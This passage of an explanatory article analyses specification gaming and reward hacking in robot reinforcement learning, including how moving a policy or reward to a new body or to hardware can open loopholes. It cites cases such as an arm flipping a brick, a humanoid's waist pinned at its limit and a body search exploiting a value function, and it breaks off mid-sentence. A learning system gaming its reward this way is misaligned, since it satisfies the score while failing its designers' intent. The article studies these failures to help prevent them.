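# Specification gaming and unintended behaviour when learned robot policies move to new bodies and environments

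## What is specification gaming, and what changes when a policy moves to another robot?

Specification gaming is behaviour that satisfies an objective as written without achieving what its designer wanted. In robotics it arises mainly in reinforcement learning, where a computer program improves a robot's behaviour by trial and error, guided by a numerical score. Engineers usually run the trial and error in a physics simulator, where falls do no damage, and then load the resulting policy onto a physical robot. Sometimes they transfer the policy, or the score used to train it, to a robot whose shape, motors or sensors differ. Any of these moves can expose or create a gap between the score and the designer's intention. Most of the direct evidence concerns the move from simulator to hardware, and researchers have traced fewer cases to a change of body.

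### One walking robot, from reward to hardware

In *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) trained a policy that makes the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot, walk at whatever speed an operator commands. A *policy*, also called a controller, is a function that turns the robot's observations, such as its joint angles and the tilt of its body, into actions, typically a target angle for each joint. Here the function is a neural network.

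At every time step, the simulator computes a *reward*, a single number. Seo and colleagues built theirs from fewer than ten terms. The robot earns reward for matching the commanded speed and turning rate, lifting its swinging foot to a set height, and every time step on which it has not fallen. It loses reward for leaning, crossing its feet, extreme joint positions, and jerky commands. None of these terms describes walking itself, but the designers expect a robot that collects as much reward as it can to end up walking.

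Training maximises the *return*, the sum of rewards over time with later ones discounted:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here γ is a number a little below 1. Seo and colleagues found that 0.97 worked well for walking, so a reward about 23 steps ahead counts half as much as one now. A policy's value, J(π), is its average return over many attempts. Thousands of simulated robots attempt the task in parallel, and the learning algorithm repeatedly adjusts the network to raise J(π). Training took 15 minutes on one graphics card. The simulator also shoved the robots every few seconds and varied their mass, friction and motor response. This is *domain randomisation*, which is meant to keep the policy from depending on one exact set of physical values.

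After that the engineers freeze the network and run it on the physical robot. If they do no further training there, the move is a *zero-shot transfer*. *Multi-Gait Learning for Humanoid Robots Using Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes this step in detail for another humanoid, one with twelve driven leg joints. The network ran on the robot's onboard computer 50 times a second. A low-level loop called a PD controller, which acts on each joint like a spring and a damper, turned the network's target angles into torques 500 times a second, compared with 200 in the simulator. The robot also had no sensor for its own forward speed. The simulator had supplied the exact speed, and the walking policy had earned reward for matching it to the command. On hardware, Wu and colleagues filled those inputs with zeros and left the network to infer speed from its last 21 observations.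 The robot could therefore run the policy, but nobody could have calculated the reward's speed term from its own sensors, which matters for diagnosis.

### When the score and the intention come apart

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) gives the definition at the top of this page and collects around 60 examples. It uses "task specification" to include the training environment as well as the reward. For a robot, it makes sense to add reference motions and the pass marks of tests, since these also stand in for what the designer intends.

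One example comes from *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (Popov, Heess and colleagues, 2017), which used a simulated robot arm with six joints and a three-fingered gripper. The arm had 7.5 seconds to pick up one Duplo brick and put it on another. Rewarding only a finished stack taught the arm nothing, because random movement practically never produces one. The researchers therefore added smaller rewards of 0.125 for reaching the brick and 0.25 for grasping it, compared with 1 for the stack. The program counted the brick as grasped when it was at least 3 cm above the table, because the researchers assumed that only a held brick could be that high.

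That reasoning depends on where the brick's height is measured. One version of the reward measured it at the wrong point, and the arm learned to flip the brick over. According to Krakovna and colleagues, the reward was based on the height of the brick's bottom face, which is on top when the brick is upside down. A fuller specification would also have required the top face to be above the bottom one, and the bottom face to line up with the brick beneath. Popov and colleagues reported a related failure in which the arm held on to the brick and never stacked it, because letting go would have ended the grasping reward before the stacking reward arrived. Their final policies stacked the bricks from 95.5% of 1,000 random starting positions.

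This all happened in simulation and no policy was transferred, so the case is evidence about rewards, not transfer. But the flip did not depend on a fault in the simulator's physics, and a physical arm with the same reward could flip a physical brick. Krakovna and colleagues also describe a simulated walker that hooked its legs together and slid along the ground, which worked only because of an error in the simulated physics. Specification gaming that relies on such an error is called *simulator exploitation*, and it would probably stop working on hardware.

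Designers now routinely guard against small loopholes. For example, Wu and colleagues' reward for humanoid jumping includes a penalty that they say is meant to prevent spurious small hops.

### A formal definition, and where the body enters

Some researchers speak of "reward hacking" instead. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave that term a mathematical form. Take a true reward R₁, which scores what the designer wants, and a proxy R₂, which the designer actually wrote. Let J₁ and J₂ be a policy's value under each. The pair is *hackable*, relative to a given set of policies and a given environment, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

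J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

In other words, switching from π′ to π raises the proxy's return and lowers the true one.

Their worked example is a household robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. Suppose the proxy rewards only the attic. Cleaning just the attic then earns a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 1, while cleaning the bedroom and kitchen earns a proxy reward of 0 and a true reward of 2. The worse plan scores higher on the proxy, so the pair of reward functions is hackable. If the proxy rewards both the attic and the bedroom, no plan scores higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward, so the pair is unhackable.

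The environment in this definition includes the robot's body, because the body helps determine what each action does. Skalse and colleagues do not vary the body, but their example can be extended to do so. If the robot with the attic-only proxy has a battery that lasts for one room, it can clean the attic, the bedroom, the kitchen or nothing. The proxy and the true reward never rank two of these plans in opposite orders, so the pair is unhackable. With a battery that lasts for three rooms, the same two rewards become hackable. Cleaning only the attic was the best the robot could do with the smaller battery, but with the larger one it leaves two rooms dirty and still earns the maximum proxy reward.

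This depends on having only a short list of plans, though. Skalse and colleagues also prove that over the set of all stochastic policies (those that choose actions with some randomness), two rewards can be unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or if one of them gives every policy the same value. A policy's value is a linear function of how often it visits each combination of state and action. If policies can vary in every direction, some small change of behaviour will raise the value under one reward and lower it under the other, unless one of those two conditions holds. The proof makes no assumption about how the environment responds to actions, so it holds for any robot body that the framework can describe.

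For a walking robot with a neural network policy, asking whether a move has made the reward hackable isn't very informative, because it almost certainly was already. A new body changes which bad behaviours are physically possible and how easily training finds them, and the theorem covers neither. The paper that presents the theorem calls its own definition arguably too strict and adds that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". It cites experiments by Pan and colleagues, who deliberately wrote flawed proxy rewards and got reward hacking in five of nine settings.

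*Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a less demanding test, which compares the optimised policy with a *base policy*, an ordinary way of doing the task. Reward hacking has occurred if optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than the base policy's. In the paper's traffic example, the true reward is shorter total commuting time and the base policy is typical human driving. This test is probably easier to use for robots, since there is often an older controller to compare with.

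### What differs between source and target

The *source* is the body and environment in which a policy learned; the *target* is the one it moves to. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, catalogue the differences for the case where the source is a simulator and the target is the physical robot it models, the *sim-to-real gap*:

- **Physics.** Simulators mostly treat robot parts as perfectly rigid and simplify contact and friction. They rarely model the battery, whose voltage drops under load and takes some of the motors' torque with it.
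- **Sensors.** Real noise depends on motion, temperature and lighting, where many simulators add plain random noise of fixed size.
- **Low-level control.** Motors lag, gears have play, and the manufacturer's firmware may filter or cap commands in ways that the user cannot inspect.
- **Surroundings.** Real floors carry debris, real networks lose data, and laboratories add safety limits such as virtual walls that the simulator lacks.

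*Closing the Reality Gap* (2026) gives a similar list for a dexterous robot hand and adds that, on hardware, the policy encounters situations that never came up in training.

*Intelligence Across Embodiments* (Ai, Christensen and Su, 2026) defines a robot's *embodiment* as the sensing, shape, kinematics, dynamics, motors and low-level control through which it interacts with the world. Under a similar definition in *Physical AI* (2026), replacing a two-jaw gripper with a dexterous hand changes the embodiment even if the arm stays the same. *The Embodiment Gap in Robot Foundation Models* (Domae, Shirai and colleagues, 2026) points out that two robots may accept the same command, such as "move the hand by this much", but carry it out differently. A hand with a different number of fingers can need a different grasp even to lift a cup.

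Domae and colleagues distinguish moving a policy to another robot from sim-to-real transfer on a single robot. This distinction is useful because evidence about one is weak evidence about the other. The boundary is not sharp, though, because motors wear and sensors drift, and Ai and colleagues note that the same robot can therefore become a somewhat different target. They also warn that knowing a target robot was "unseen" tells us little about how hard the transfer was. For a policy trained on a standard G1, a G1 with a heavier backpack and a four-legged robot are both unseen.

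### Moving a policy and moving a reward

"Transferring" a robot skill can mean either running a frozen policy on the new robot or using the same reward to train a new policy on that robot.

Once a robot is running a frozen policy, the reward plays no part, so the robot cannot discover a new loophole unless someone resumes training. It can only repeat what it learned on the source, though the same actions may have different effects on the target. Reusing a reward to train on the target starts a new search, which can find behaviour the old body was incapable of, as with the larger battery. This distinction holds whether the reward is hand-written or a learned model. Fine-tuning mixes the two operations, because an existing policy continues to learn on the target.

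Seo and colleagues reused nearly the same reward across two humanoids, the G1 and the Booster T1, training a separate policy for each. They then transferred each policy zero-shot from the simulator to its own physical robot, but did not transfer either policy between humanoids. The specifications also differed slightly because the simulator varied the centre of mass only for the G1. The work shows that a short reward can work on two fairly similar bodies. It did not set out to look for gaming, and its training curves for walking plot the speed-tracking reward, so a policy that gamed that term would have scored well on them.

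### Telling the failures apart

Two other kinds of failure can look like specification gaming. In *goal misgeneralisation*, the reward was correct in training, but in a new situation the policy competently pursues something else. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on a video game that rewarded it only for reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they put the coin elsewhere, the agent dodged every obstacle, generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. In a *capability failure*, the policy cannot control the target. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, produced one by turning a game agent's view upside down, after which it got stuck. Both demonstrations took place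 in simulated game worlds, with no robot and no change of body.

The border with specification gaming is not always clear. Someone chose to put the coin at the end of those levels, so if the training environment is part of the specification, the result could be called a specification error. A workable convention is that if the reward on the target correctly scores the bad behaviour as bad, the robot was not gaming the reward there.

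That suggests measuring both the specified reward and the intended outcome on the source and on the target. The outcome needs to be measured separately from the reward, for example by having a person check whether the bricks are stacked.

| Failure | Source: reward | Source: outcome | Target: reward | Target: outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamed reward, already present on the source | high | poor | high | poor |
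| Gamed reward, opened by the move | high | good | high | poor |
| Simulator exploitation, on moving to hardware | high | poor, or good only in the simulator | low | poor |
| Goal misgeneralisation | high | good | low | poor, with competent behaviour towards another end |
| Capability failure | high | good | low | poor, without competent behaviour |

The outcome columns are needed because the reward alone can't show whether a policy is gaming it. Aljalbout and colleagues define a *performance gap* as the absolute difference between a policy's expected return in simulation and in reality, |J_sim(π) − J_real(π)|. A policy that games its reward equally well in both has a gap of zero, so by this measure it has transferred perfectly.

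Simulator exploitation, goal misgeneralisation and capability failure can all produce the same four readings in the table, so telling them apart requires watching what the robot does. For example, the hand policies in *UniBYD* (2025) succeeded in over 95% of simulated attempts and 62% of attempts on the physical robot, on average, which is consistent with any of the three. Shah and colleagues propose counting a policy as capable of a task if brief retraining is enough for it to do the task well. This test is lenient for robots, because a policy that falls over when the motors respond late might also pass it. Their other requirement, that the behaviour make sense as the pursuit of some other goal, would rule out such a case as goal misgeneralisation.

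When a policy moves to another body inside the same simulator, any error in the simulator's physics is still there. A policy that exploits the error can therefore keep getting a high reward, and the exploitation will look like ordinary reward gaming.

The column for reward on the target is often empty because, as Aljalbout and colleagues note, rewards in simulation may use information that no real sensor provides, such as exact collisions. Without that reward, gaming that the move made possible can't be distinguished from the three failures below it in the table. The outcome measure is also a kind of specification, and a robot can meet its success criterion in ways that nobody wanted. Faults can also coincide. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes the case in which designers specify a goal imperfectly and the system then also generalises it badly. Four measurements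 of one robot can't show how much of the damage came from each fault.

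## Why can a hand-written reward that worked on one body produce the wrong behaviour on another?

A hand-written reward is usually a weighted sum of bonuses and penalties. Designers choose the weights by training a policy, watching the robot and adjusting, so the final weights suit that robot. If they use the same formula to train a policy for a new robot, a different behaviour can score highest. Most of the evidence on how this happens comes from simulation, and only some of it involves rewards that somebody actually moved between bodies.

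### Penalties that grow with the body

Many rewards penalise the sum of the squared joint torques. If a robot with 24 joints uses the same torque at each joint as a 12-joint robot, its penalty is twice as large. The reward for walking at the right speed has a fixed maximum, so it does not grow to match.

A small calculation shows how this can change the best behaviour. Bohlinger, Czechmanowski and colleagues (2024), in *One Policy to Run Them All*, rewarded speed with the term

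r = exp(−|v − c|² / 0.25),

where v is the robot's velocity and c the commanded one, both in metres per second. Before weighting, a perfect match earns 1. A robot that stands still when the command is 0.5 m/s earns e⁻¹, or about 0.37, so walking as commanded is worth an extra 0.63 per time step. Now suppose that walking costs 0.04 per joint and standing costs nothing (both numbers are invented for the example). With 12 joints the penalty is 0.48, and walking comes out ahead. With 24 joints it is 0.96, and a policy that maximises reward will stand still. The move to a larger body has opened a way to game the reward.

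Dividing the penalty by the number of joints removes this particular problem. If the designer also rescales the weight so that the 12-joint robot still loses 0.48, the 24-joint robot loses 0.48 as well, and both get more reward by walking.

*PolyMorph* (Oh, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of division while training a single neural network to control simulated robots with two, three and four legs, weighing from 11 kg to 135 kg. It divided the penalties on joint torque, position, velocity, acceleration and jerky commands by the number of driven joints, and the terms for foot clearance and time in the air by the number of legs. It then trained a second policy without the divisions but otherwise identically, and scored both with the same evaluation reward.

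| Measurement | With division | Without division |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between joint count and scale of joint-related reward, early in training | 0.256 | 0.904 |
| Variation in joint-related reward across body types (standard deviation divided by mean) | 0.136 | 1.370 |
| Variation in foot-related reward across body types | 0.527 | 1.413 |
| Return in evaluation | 5.024 | 1.109 |
| Average termination rate (attempts cut short, for example by a fall) | 0.030% | 1.556% |
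| Gap in termination rate | 0.059 points | 4.653 points |

Without the divisions, the return fell by nearly four fifths. This is good evidence that scale matters but weaker evidence about gaming, for two reasons. First, all the robots shared one network, so large penalties from some robots could disturb what the network learned about the others. Oh and colleagues mention that large differences in scale can destabilise training. A designer who trains a separate policy for each robot avoids that problem and faces only the altered balance between speed and effort. Second, the measurements don't show what the low-scoring robots did. Some may have found an unwanted behaviour that scored well under the training reward, and others may have failed to learn.

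The divisions also did not even out every difference between bodies. When Oh and colleagues gave every robot an equal share of the training, the humanoid Atlas failed to learn, and its reward fell as training went on. Atlas learned once they gave more of the training to robots with low rewards.

A joint count also leaves out weight. *Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion* (2025) describes about 1,000 computer-generated humanoids, quadrupeds and hexapods, each with its own policy trained by reinforcement learning. The reward averaged joint terms over joints and foot terms over feet, but its scale still differed between the three classes, partly because humanoids are less stable and press harder on the ground.

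A penalty on the squared force at each foot is about 46 times larger for a standing Unitree H1, a humanoid, than for a standing Unitree Go2, a quadruped, even when averaged over feet. The H1 weighs 51.4 kg and carries about 252 newtons on each of its two feet, while the Go2 weighs 15.2 kg and carries about 37 newtons on each of its four. Torque grows even faster with size. An exact copy of a robot at twice the height has eight times the mass and lever arms twice as long, so holding the same pose takes 16 times the torque and the squared-torque penalty is 256 times larger.

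Designers have mostly dealt with this by hand. Bohlinger and colleagues trained one policy on 16 robots and adjusted 7 of the 14 reward weights from robot to robot. Their weight for squared torque was 20 times larger on the OP3, a 3 kg humanoid (0.0004), than on Talos, a 93 kg one (0.00002). In *Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion*, one set of weights worked for all the generated robots, but the researchers changed four of them for humanoids to improve gait style. They raised the weights for matching forward and turning speed by half, tripled the penalty for leaving the normal pose, and cut the foot-force penalty by a quarter. These modest changes suggest that a robot can still learn to walk when its reward weights are fairly unbalanced.

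The relative size of the penalties also matters during training. Bohlinger and colleagues set the total reward to zero whenever the penalties exceeded the rest. A slightly clumsy step and a very clumsy one can then both score zero, which gives the learning algorithm no signal for improving. They therefore started the penalties at zero and raised them gradually, over 12 million training steps for the four-legged Unitree A1 and over 80 million for the humanoid Talos. They say an unstable robot can get stuck if it has to learn to balance and satisfy the penalties at the same time. A schedule that suits a quadruped may therefore be too fast for a humanoid, even if the final weights are right.

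### Joints that the reward leaves out

In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Bora (2026) describes training a simulated humanoid to walk on rough ground with reward settings taken from another robot. The settings included a penalty on twisting the waist. The other robot turns by rotating its legs at the hips, but Bora's robot has a waist that twists and no hip joint that rotates this way. The penalty made less sense on this body, so Bora removed it.

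The waist then turned to its limit of 45 degrees and stayed there for 100% of time steps. This policy's training statistics looked better than those of the policy Bora later trained with a corrected reward. Its average reward was 27.4, compared with 25.7 for the later policy, and the robot fell in 2.8% of attempts, compared with 5.3%.

Let q be the waist angle, and let g(q) be its indirect effect on the return, through things such as balance. If no reward term depends directly on q, only g determines where the waist ends up. If g rises across the whole range, even by a tiny amount per degree, its maximum is at the end of the range. A weak side effect is therefore enough to push the waist to its mechanical stop, because nothing opposes it before then.

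Now add a penalty μ(q − q₀)², where q₀ is the normal angle and μ sets the strength. At the upper limit q_max, the slope of the total is

g′(q_max) − 2μ(q_max − q₀).

If this is negative, the robot earns more reward by backing away from the limit. For a normal angle of zero and a limit of 45 degrees, or 0.785 radians, this happens whenever g′ at the limit is below about 1.57μ. Even a mild penalty can therefore be enough if the side effect is also mild. The strength of the side effect depends on the body, and a designer can't work it out from the reward formula.

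The two average rewards are hard to compare because they probably come from different formulas. One policy had a waist term and the other did not, and a robot with fewer demands on it tends to score higher. The fall rates are easier to compare, but all of Bora's results come from one simulated robot and one random seed. Another run might have ended with the waist turned the other way, or with fewer falls for the corrected policy. The case does show that a policy can have a serious fault in posture and still have good figures for both reward and falls. The fall rate is measured separately from the reward, but it would not have exposed this fault either, so somebody had to look at the waist to find it.

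Bora's remedy was to give the robot a target waist angle at each moment and reward it for matching that target. The target is zero half of the time and otherwise up to 0.7 radians (40 degrees) to either side. Bora also recommends that the reward include every motorised joint and penalise each one for nearing its limits.

This advice matters most when a reward moves to a body with more joints. Bohlinger and colleagues gave the term that penalises joints for leaving their normal positions a weight of zero on all nine of their quadrupeds and between 0.15 and 0.4 on their five humanoids. Copying the quadruped weights to a humanoid would remove the only term that pulls its arms and waist towards a normal pose. Their separate penalty near joint limits might still keep the waist from reaching its limit, but it would allow many strange postures within that limit. This is a prediction from the published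 weights, and Bohlinger and colleagues did not test it.

### Rewards that are flat near the target

The speed term in the first example is a bell curve, which roboticists call a Gaussian kernel. They like it because it is smooth and never exceeds 1. But Bora shows that its flat top lets a robot drift when it should be standing still.

Suppose that the command is zero and the robot creeps forward at speed v. Its reward for matching the command is exp(−v²/σ²), where σ sets the width of the bell. Let g(v) again collect every other effect of creeping on the return. For example, a robot may find it easier to balance while taking small steps than while standing. The total is

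f(v) = exp(−v²/σ²) + g(v),

and its slope is

f′(v) = −(2v/σ²) exp(−v²/σ²) + g′(v).

At v = 0 the first part is zero, so f′(0) = g′(0). If g′(0) is positive, however small, then f is rising at zero and the best speed is not zero.

The loss from drifting is about v²/σ² when v is small, while the gain is proportional to v, so the gain is always larger at low enough speeds. With σ = 0.5, a robot drifting at 0.2 m/s still receives exp(−0.04/0.25) = exp(−0.16), or about 0.85. It loses only 15% of the term while moving 12 metres a minute without being told to move. Bora found that a policy trained with this reward crept forward whenever the command was zero.

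The drift speed depends on the body and on the bell's width, σ. If g rises linearly with slope a, setting f′(v) to zero gives a best speed of roughly aσ²/2, which is 0.05 m/s for σ = 0.5 and a = 0.4. A narrower bell reduces the drift but would provide almost no training signal early on. With σ = 0.1, a robot that is 0.5 m/s away from its target receives a reward of exp(−25), which is practically zero, and a robot slightly closer to the target also receives practically zero.

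Bora instead added a penalty proportional to speed, −λ|v|, which applies only when the command is zero. The slope just above zero becomes g′(0) − λ. If λ is larger than g′(0), the total falls as soon as the robot creeps forward. Creeping backwards also lowers the total, because the penalty grows and g falls, so standing still is at least a local optimum. With λ = 1.5, Bora measured a remaining drift of 0.01 to 0.04 m/s.

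The condition on λ contains g′(0), which can change with the body. A quadruped can stand without effort, so it probably gains little by creeping, and a designer who tuned the reward on one might never see the problem. A tall humanoid on two small feet may gain much more. *Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion* uses σ = 0.5 in the speed term for quadrupeds, hexapods and humanoids alike, so designers do reuse the same bell on very different bodies. The proof holds for any body, but Bora measured the drift on only one, so the comparison with a quadruped is an inference. The value 1.5 worked for Bora's robot but may be too small for another.

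### Reference motions that the body cannot perform

For skills more complicated than walking, designers often specify a reference motion, which is a list of joint angles over time for the robot to copy. The reward is again a bell curve, this time in the distance between the robot's joint angles and the reference, usually with a large penalty for falling. This works well if the robot can physically perform the motion, but it may be unable to if the reference was made for another body or drawn by hand.

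When it does, maximising the reward gives a motion that the robot can perform and that lies close to the reference as the reward measures closeness. Bora points out that "close" in joint angles need not mean similar in the way that matters. In Bora's example the simulated humanoid was supposed to stand on one leg and lift the other. The learned policy kept both feet on the ground. Most of its joint angles were near the reference and it never fell, so it collected much of the reward without performing the skill. (Bora's training programme even promoted the policy to harder versions, but that was a fault in the pass mark.)

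The robot could not balance on one foot as Bora's reference required, although the reference looked sound because every angle was within the limits of its joint. A robot can hold still on one foot only if its centre of mass, the average position of its weight, is directly above some part of that foot. In Bora's reference, the centre of mass was 0.21 m to the side of the supporting foot. Bora made seven changes to the reward, the starting conditions and the amount of random exploration. Each improved the quantity it was aimed at, but none got the robot to stand on one leg. This is expected, because a new reward term only changes which of the physically possible motions scores best.

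The repair, worked out from geometry, was to tilt the supporting leg sideways at the hip, and the ankle by the same angle in the opposite direction to keep the sole flat. Each degree of tilt moved the centre of mass by about 0.0095 m, so closing the 0.21 m gap needed about 22 degrees. Bora used 20 degrees, which was within the joint's limit of 27 and left 0.02 m of the gap.

A possible reference was still not enough by itself. A policy that had to discover the sideways lean from reward tilted the leg by only 1 to 3 degrees instead of 20. The likely reason is that lifting the foot before learning to lean makes the robot fall, and falling is expensive. Bora got round this by adding the reference directly to the motor commands:

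target angle = standing angle + 0.5 × policy output + reference.

If the policy outputs zero, the robot plays back the reference, so training only has to correct the errors. With the repaired motion, playback alone kept the foot off the ground throughout.

Bora wrote this reference for the same robot that failed to perform it, so the case doesn't show transfer between bodies. But designers could run the test each time they move a reference to a new body, because the centre of mass depends on how the body's weight is distributed. For instance, a 5 kg load held half a metre to one side would move the centre of mass of Bora's 69 kg robot by about 3.4 cm. A motion that only just passes the test without the load could fail with it, even though the joint angles are identical.

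Bora notes that motions recorded from people retain some of the person's balance, while hand-drawn motions do not. How much of that balance carries over to a robot presumably depends on how closely its proportions resemble a person's. Checking that the centre of mass stays above a foot works only for slow movements. A runner's centre of mass is often not above either foot, so a designer who applied this test to running would reject good reference motions. For fast motions, playing the reference back in simulation is a more useful check.

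### When training can change the body too

In some research, called *co-design*, the computer optimises the robot's body along with its controller. In 2018, for example, David Ha trained an agent that redesigned its own legs. The designer of such a system has to write a reward without knowing what body it will be applied to. Early simulated evolution produced tall creatures that fell over instead of walking. If the reward counts only distance, a body 2 m tall can score well in a short trial by toppling forward, because its upper end moves about 2 m.

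*Shape Your Body* (Bohlinger and Peters, 2026) closes that loophole partly through its choice of task. Simulated robots must follow randomly chosen speeds and turning rates in trials of up to 20 seconds. At 1 m/s, a robot covers 20 m in a full-length trial, and toppling over would add very little to that distance. The reward also penalises leaning, vertical movement and departures from a normal body height.

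Their method has a different weak point, which is that it adjusts the body using predicted reward instead of actual reward. They first trained a policy on many randomly altered robots, together with a *value function*, a network that predicts how much reward the policy will collect with a given body. They then froze both networks and adjusted the body to raise the prediction. They could change between 190 and 1,177 numbers per robot, including masses, link shapes, motor limits and foot sizes. A search that is good at raising the prediction can go wrong wherever the network is mistaken.

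When Bohlinger and Peters let the search run freely, it found bodies that the network wrongly rated as excellent. The search started from altered versions of the four-legged Unitree Go2. Over 50 rounds of adjustment, the predicted value rose from 2.4 to 6.2, while the return that the robots actually collected in simulation fell from 27.6 to 8.7. The two quantities are on different scales, so only their directions are comparable.

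To prevent this, they subtracted a penalty for moving away from a reference design, normally the manufacturer's:

score = predicted value − λ × (squared distance from the reference design ÷ number of design parameters).

The division serves the same purpose as dividing torque penalties by the number of joints. It gives λ a similar meaning for the Go2, which has 358 parameters, and for the six-legged robot Golem, which has 688. With λ = 100, the predicted value for the Go2 rose to 5.8 and the actual return also rose, to 41.8.

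Bohlinger and Peters also ran a version without the value function, in which only the penalty changed the body, moving it back towards the reference design. The table gives each version's average change in actual return over ten randomly altered starting bodies per robot.

| Robot | Value function only | Value function and penalty | Penalty only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unitree Go2 (four legs) | −18.93 | +20.60 | +19.60 |
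| MIT Humanoid | +2.21 | +28.84 | +27.97 |
| Golem (six legs) | +0.50 | +16.85 | +16.35 |

The last two columns are nearly the same, so most of the improvement in this experiment came from undoing the random alterations to a body that engineers had already designed well. The value function added a little. It helped far more in one other test, where the policy had trained only on other six-legged robots. With that policy, Golem's standard body scored 1.27 and the redesigned one scored 24.65, so the search had changed the body into one that the policy could control.

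The protection also depends on a good reference body. With a randomly altered body as the reference, λ = 100 was too strict for Golem, whose return fell from 2.33 to 0.06. A looser setting of λ = 20 raised it to 7.00. Disagreement among the value function's three networks, which share some layers, may be a warning sign. As the search moved further from familiar bodies, their predictions began to diverge before the actual return collapsed.

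None of this tests whether the reward favours the body the designer wants. Bohlinger and Peters note, citing Ha, that designers can add reward terms to penalise bodies that are possible but unwanted. They leave such terms out, but they do set hard limits on the physical parameters. Within those limits, the search made many tall humanoids visibly smaller, wider and more compact. The authors think this improved stability and perhaps brought the bodies closer to those the policy had learned best. A smaller robot may also incur smaller torque penalties, for the reasons of scale given earlier.

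Whether a shorter humanoid counts as specification gaming depends on what the robot is for. The redesign is a success if the robot only has to walk, but if the owner wanted it tall enough to reach a shelf, the reward left out that requirement, much as Bora's reward left out the waist. These redesigned bodies exist only in simulation, and the study did not test whether they could be built.

### Would constraints transfer better than penalties?

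A weighted penalty lets the robot trade one thing for another, for example more torque for more speed. A *constraint* sets a limit instead. The problem becomes

maximise J(π) subject to C₁(π) ≤ d₁, C₂(π) ≤ d₂, and so on,

where J(π) is the policy's value as before, each C is a quantity such as average torque or time spent near a joint limit, and each d is the most that the designer will accept. Kim, Oh and colleagues proposed training legged robots this way in *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints* (2024).

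There is a good theoretical reason to expect constraints to move between bodies more easily. One standard way to solve such a problem is to maximise

J(π) − λ₁(C₁(π) − d₁) − λ₂(C₂(π) − d₂) − …

while the algorithm adjusts each λ, raising it when the robot breaks the limit and lowering it when there is room to spare. Each λ works like a penalty weight, but the algorithm finds it afresh for every robot. In the example with 12 and 24 joints, the designer would not have to guess how much torque is worth how much speed. As long as the robot can walk within the limits, standing still no longer wins just because the robot has more joints.

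The designer still has to choose the limits, and those can also be wrong for a new body. In *Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion*, the simulated quadrupeds' hip motors produce at most 23.7 newton-metres of torque, while the humanoids' produce up to 200. A cap of 20 newton-metres would be reasonable for the quadrupeds but would probably leave the humanoids unable to stand. Setting the cap as a fraction of the motor's maximum torque solves that case, but no data sheet lists other limits, such as how far a robot may lean or how hard its foot may land.

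Bjelonic, Tischhauser and Hutter (2025), in *Towards bridging the gap*, make a similar criticism. They accept that constraints can reduce the number of reward terms, but say that in practice part of the tuning moves to choosing and scaling the constraints. They instead used a shorter reward with four terms, covering speed, energy use, collisions and the speed at which feet hit the ground. They trained a separate policy for each of three quadrupeds and ran each policy on its physical robot.

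Three of the four reward weights were the same on all three robots. The energy weight was the same for ANYmal and Tytan, which have a mass of just over 52 kg each, and eight times larger for Minimal, which has a mass of 4.2 kg. This is roughly what scale would predict, because a robot with a twelfth of the mass uses much less power, so the same energy weight would hardly affect its behaviour. The weight needed adjusting even though the energy term already accounted for the electrical properties of each robot's motors. All three robots have the same arrangement of three joints per leg, so the experiment tests a change of size much more than a change of shape. Bjelonic and colleagues credit the short reward to having fitted their simulator closely to each robot, and the same four terms might not be enough in a cruder simulator.

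Ordinary penalties can also work across very different robots without being tuned for each one. Bohlinger and colleagues repeated their training with a single set of weights for all 16 robots, from a 0.2 kg quadruped to the 93 kg Talos. They chose the weights cautiously, with high rewards for matching the commanded speed, low penalties, and the slow schedule they had used for Talos. The resulting policy was only slightly worse than the one trained with individually tuned weights, even when they scored it with the tuned rewards. They conclude that careful tuning refines a gait but isn't needed for learning to walk. Well-scaled penalties are therefore a fairly strong alternative to constraints, and a fair comparison would train the same varied set of robots with each.

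Constraints would help less with the other failures. If the designer forgets the waist, perhaps only a general rule that joints stay within 90% of their range would limit its twist, and the waist could then settle at 40.5 degrees instead of 45. A drift limit of 0.05 m/s would still allow the robot to drift at that speed. If the reference motion is impossible, constraints might make the fault visible. When the designer requires the robot both to follow the motion closely and never to fall, no policy can satisfy both limits, and the algorithm will keep reporting a violation. With a weighted sum, training would produce a compromise without reporting a violation, as it did when Bora's robot kept both feet on the ground.

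## Can a reward learned on one robot be reused on another?

When a reward is hard to write, designers can instead use *inverse reinforcement learning*, which takes an expert's demonstrations of the task and looks for a reward that the expert's behaviour maximises. The expert may be a person or an already trained policy.

Reusing a reward on a new robot is attractive because a reward could in principle specify only the goal, whereas a policy encodes the movements of one particular body. The new robot could then train on the reward and learn its own way to reach the goal. In practice, an inferred reward often encodes a good deal about the old body too. All the experiments on this question trained policies in simulation, although some of the demonstrations came from real people.

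### Why demonstrations leave the reward open

Suppose an expert robot drives straight to its charger. A reward of 1 for arriving explains this behaviour, as does a reward of 2 or a small reward for every metre of progress. Even a reward of zero for everything explains it, because every behaviour is then equally good. More demonstrations of the same kind would not identify the right reward, since they would be consistent with all of these.

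Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, call such a reward *partially identifiable*, meaning that even unlimited data can only narrow it down to a set of possible rewards. They point out that this ambiguity is harmless if every reward in the set leads to the same result when it is used. For it to be harmless when a reward is reused on a new robot, every reward that fits the demonstrations on the old robot would need to have the same best policy on the new one.

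Ng, Harada and Russell described an important source of ambiguity in 1999, now called *potential-based shaping*. Take any function Φ that assigns a number, the potential, to each state. Whenever the robot moves from state s to state s′, add

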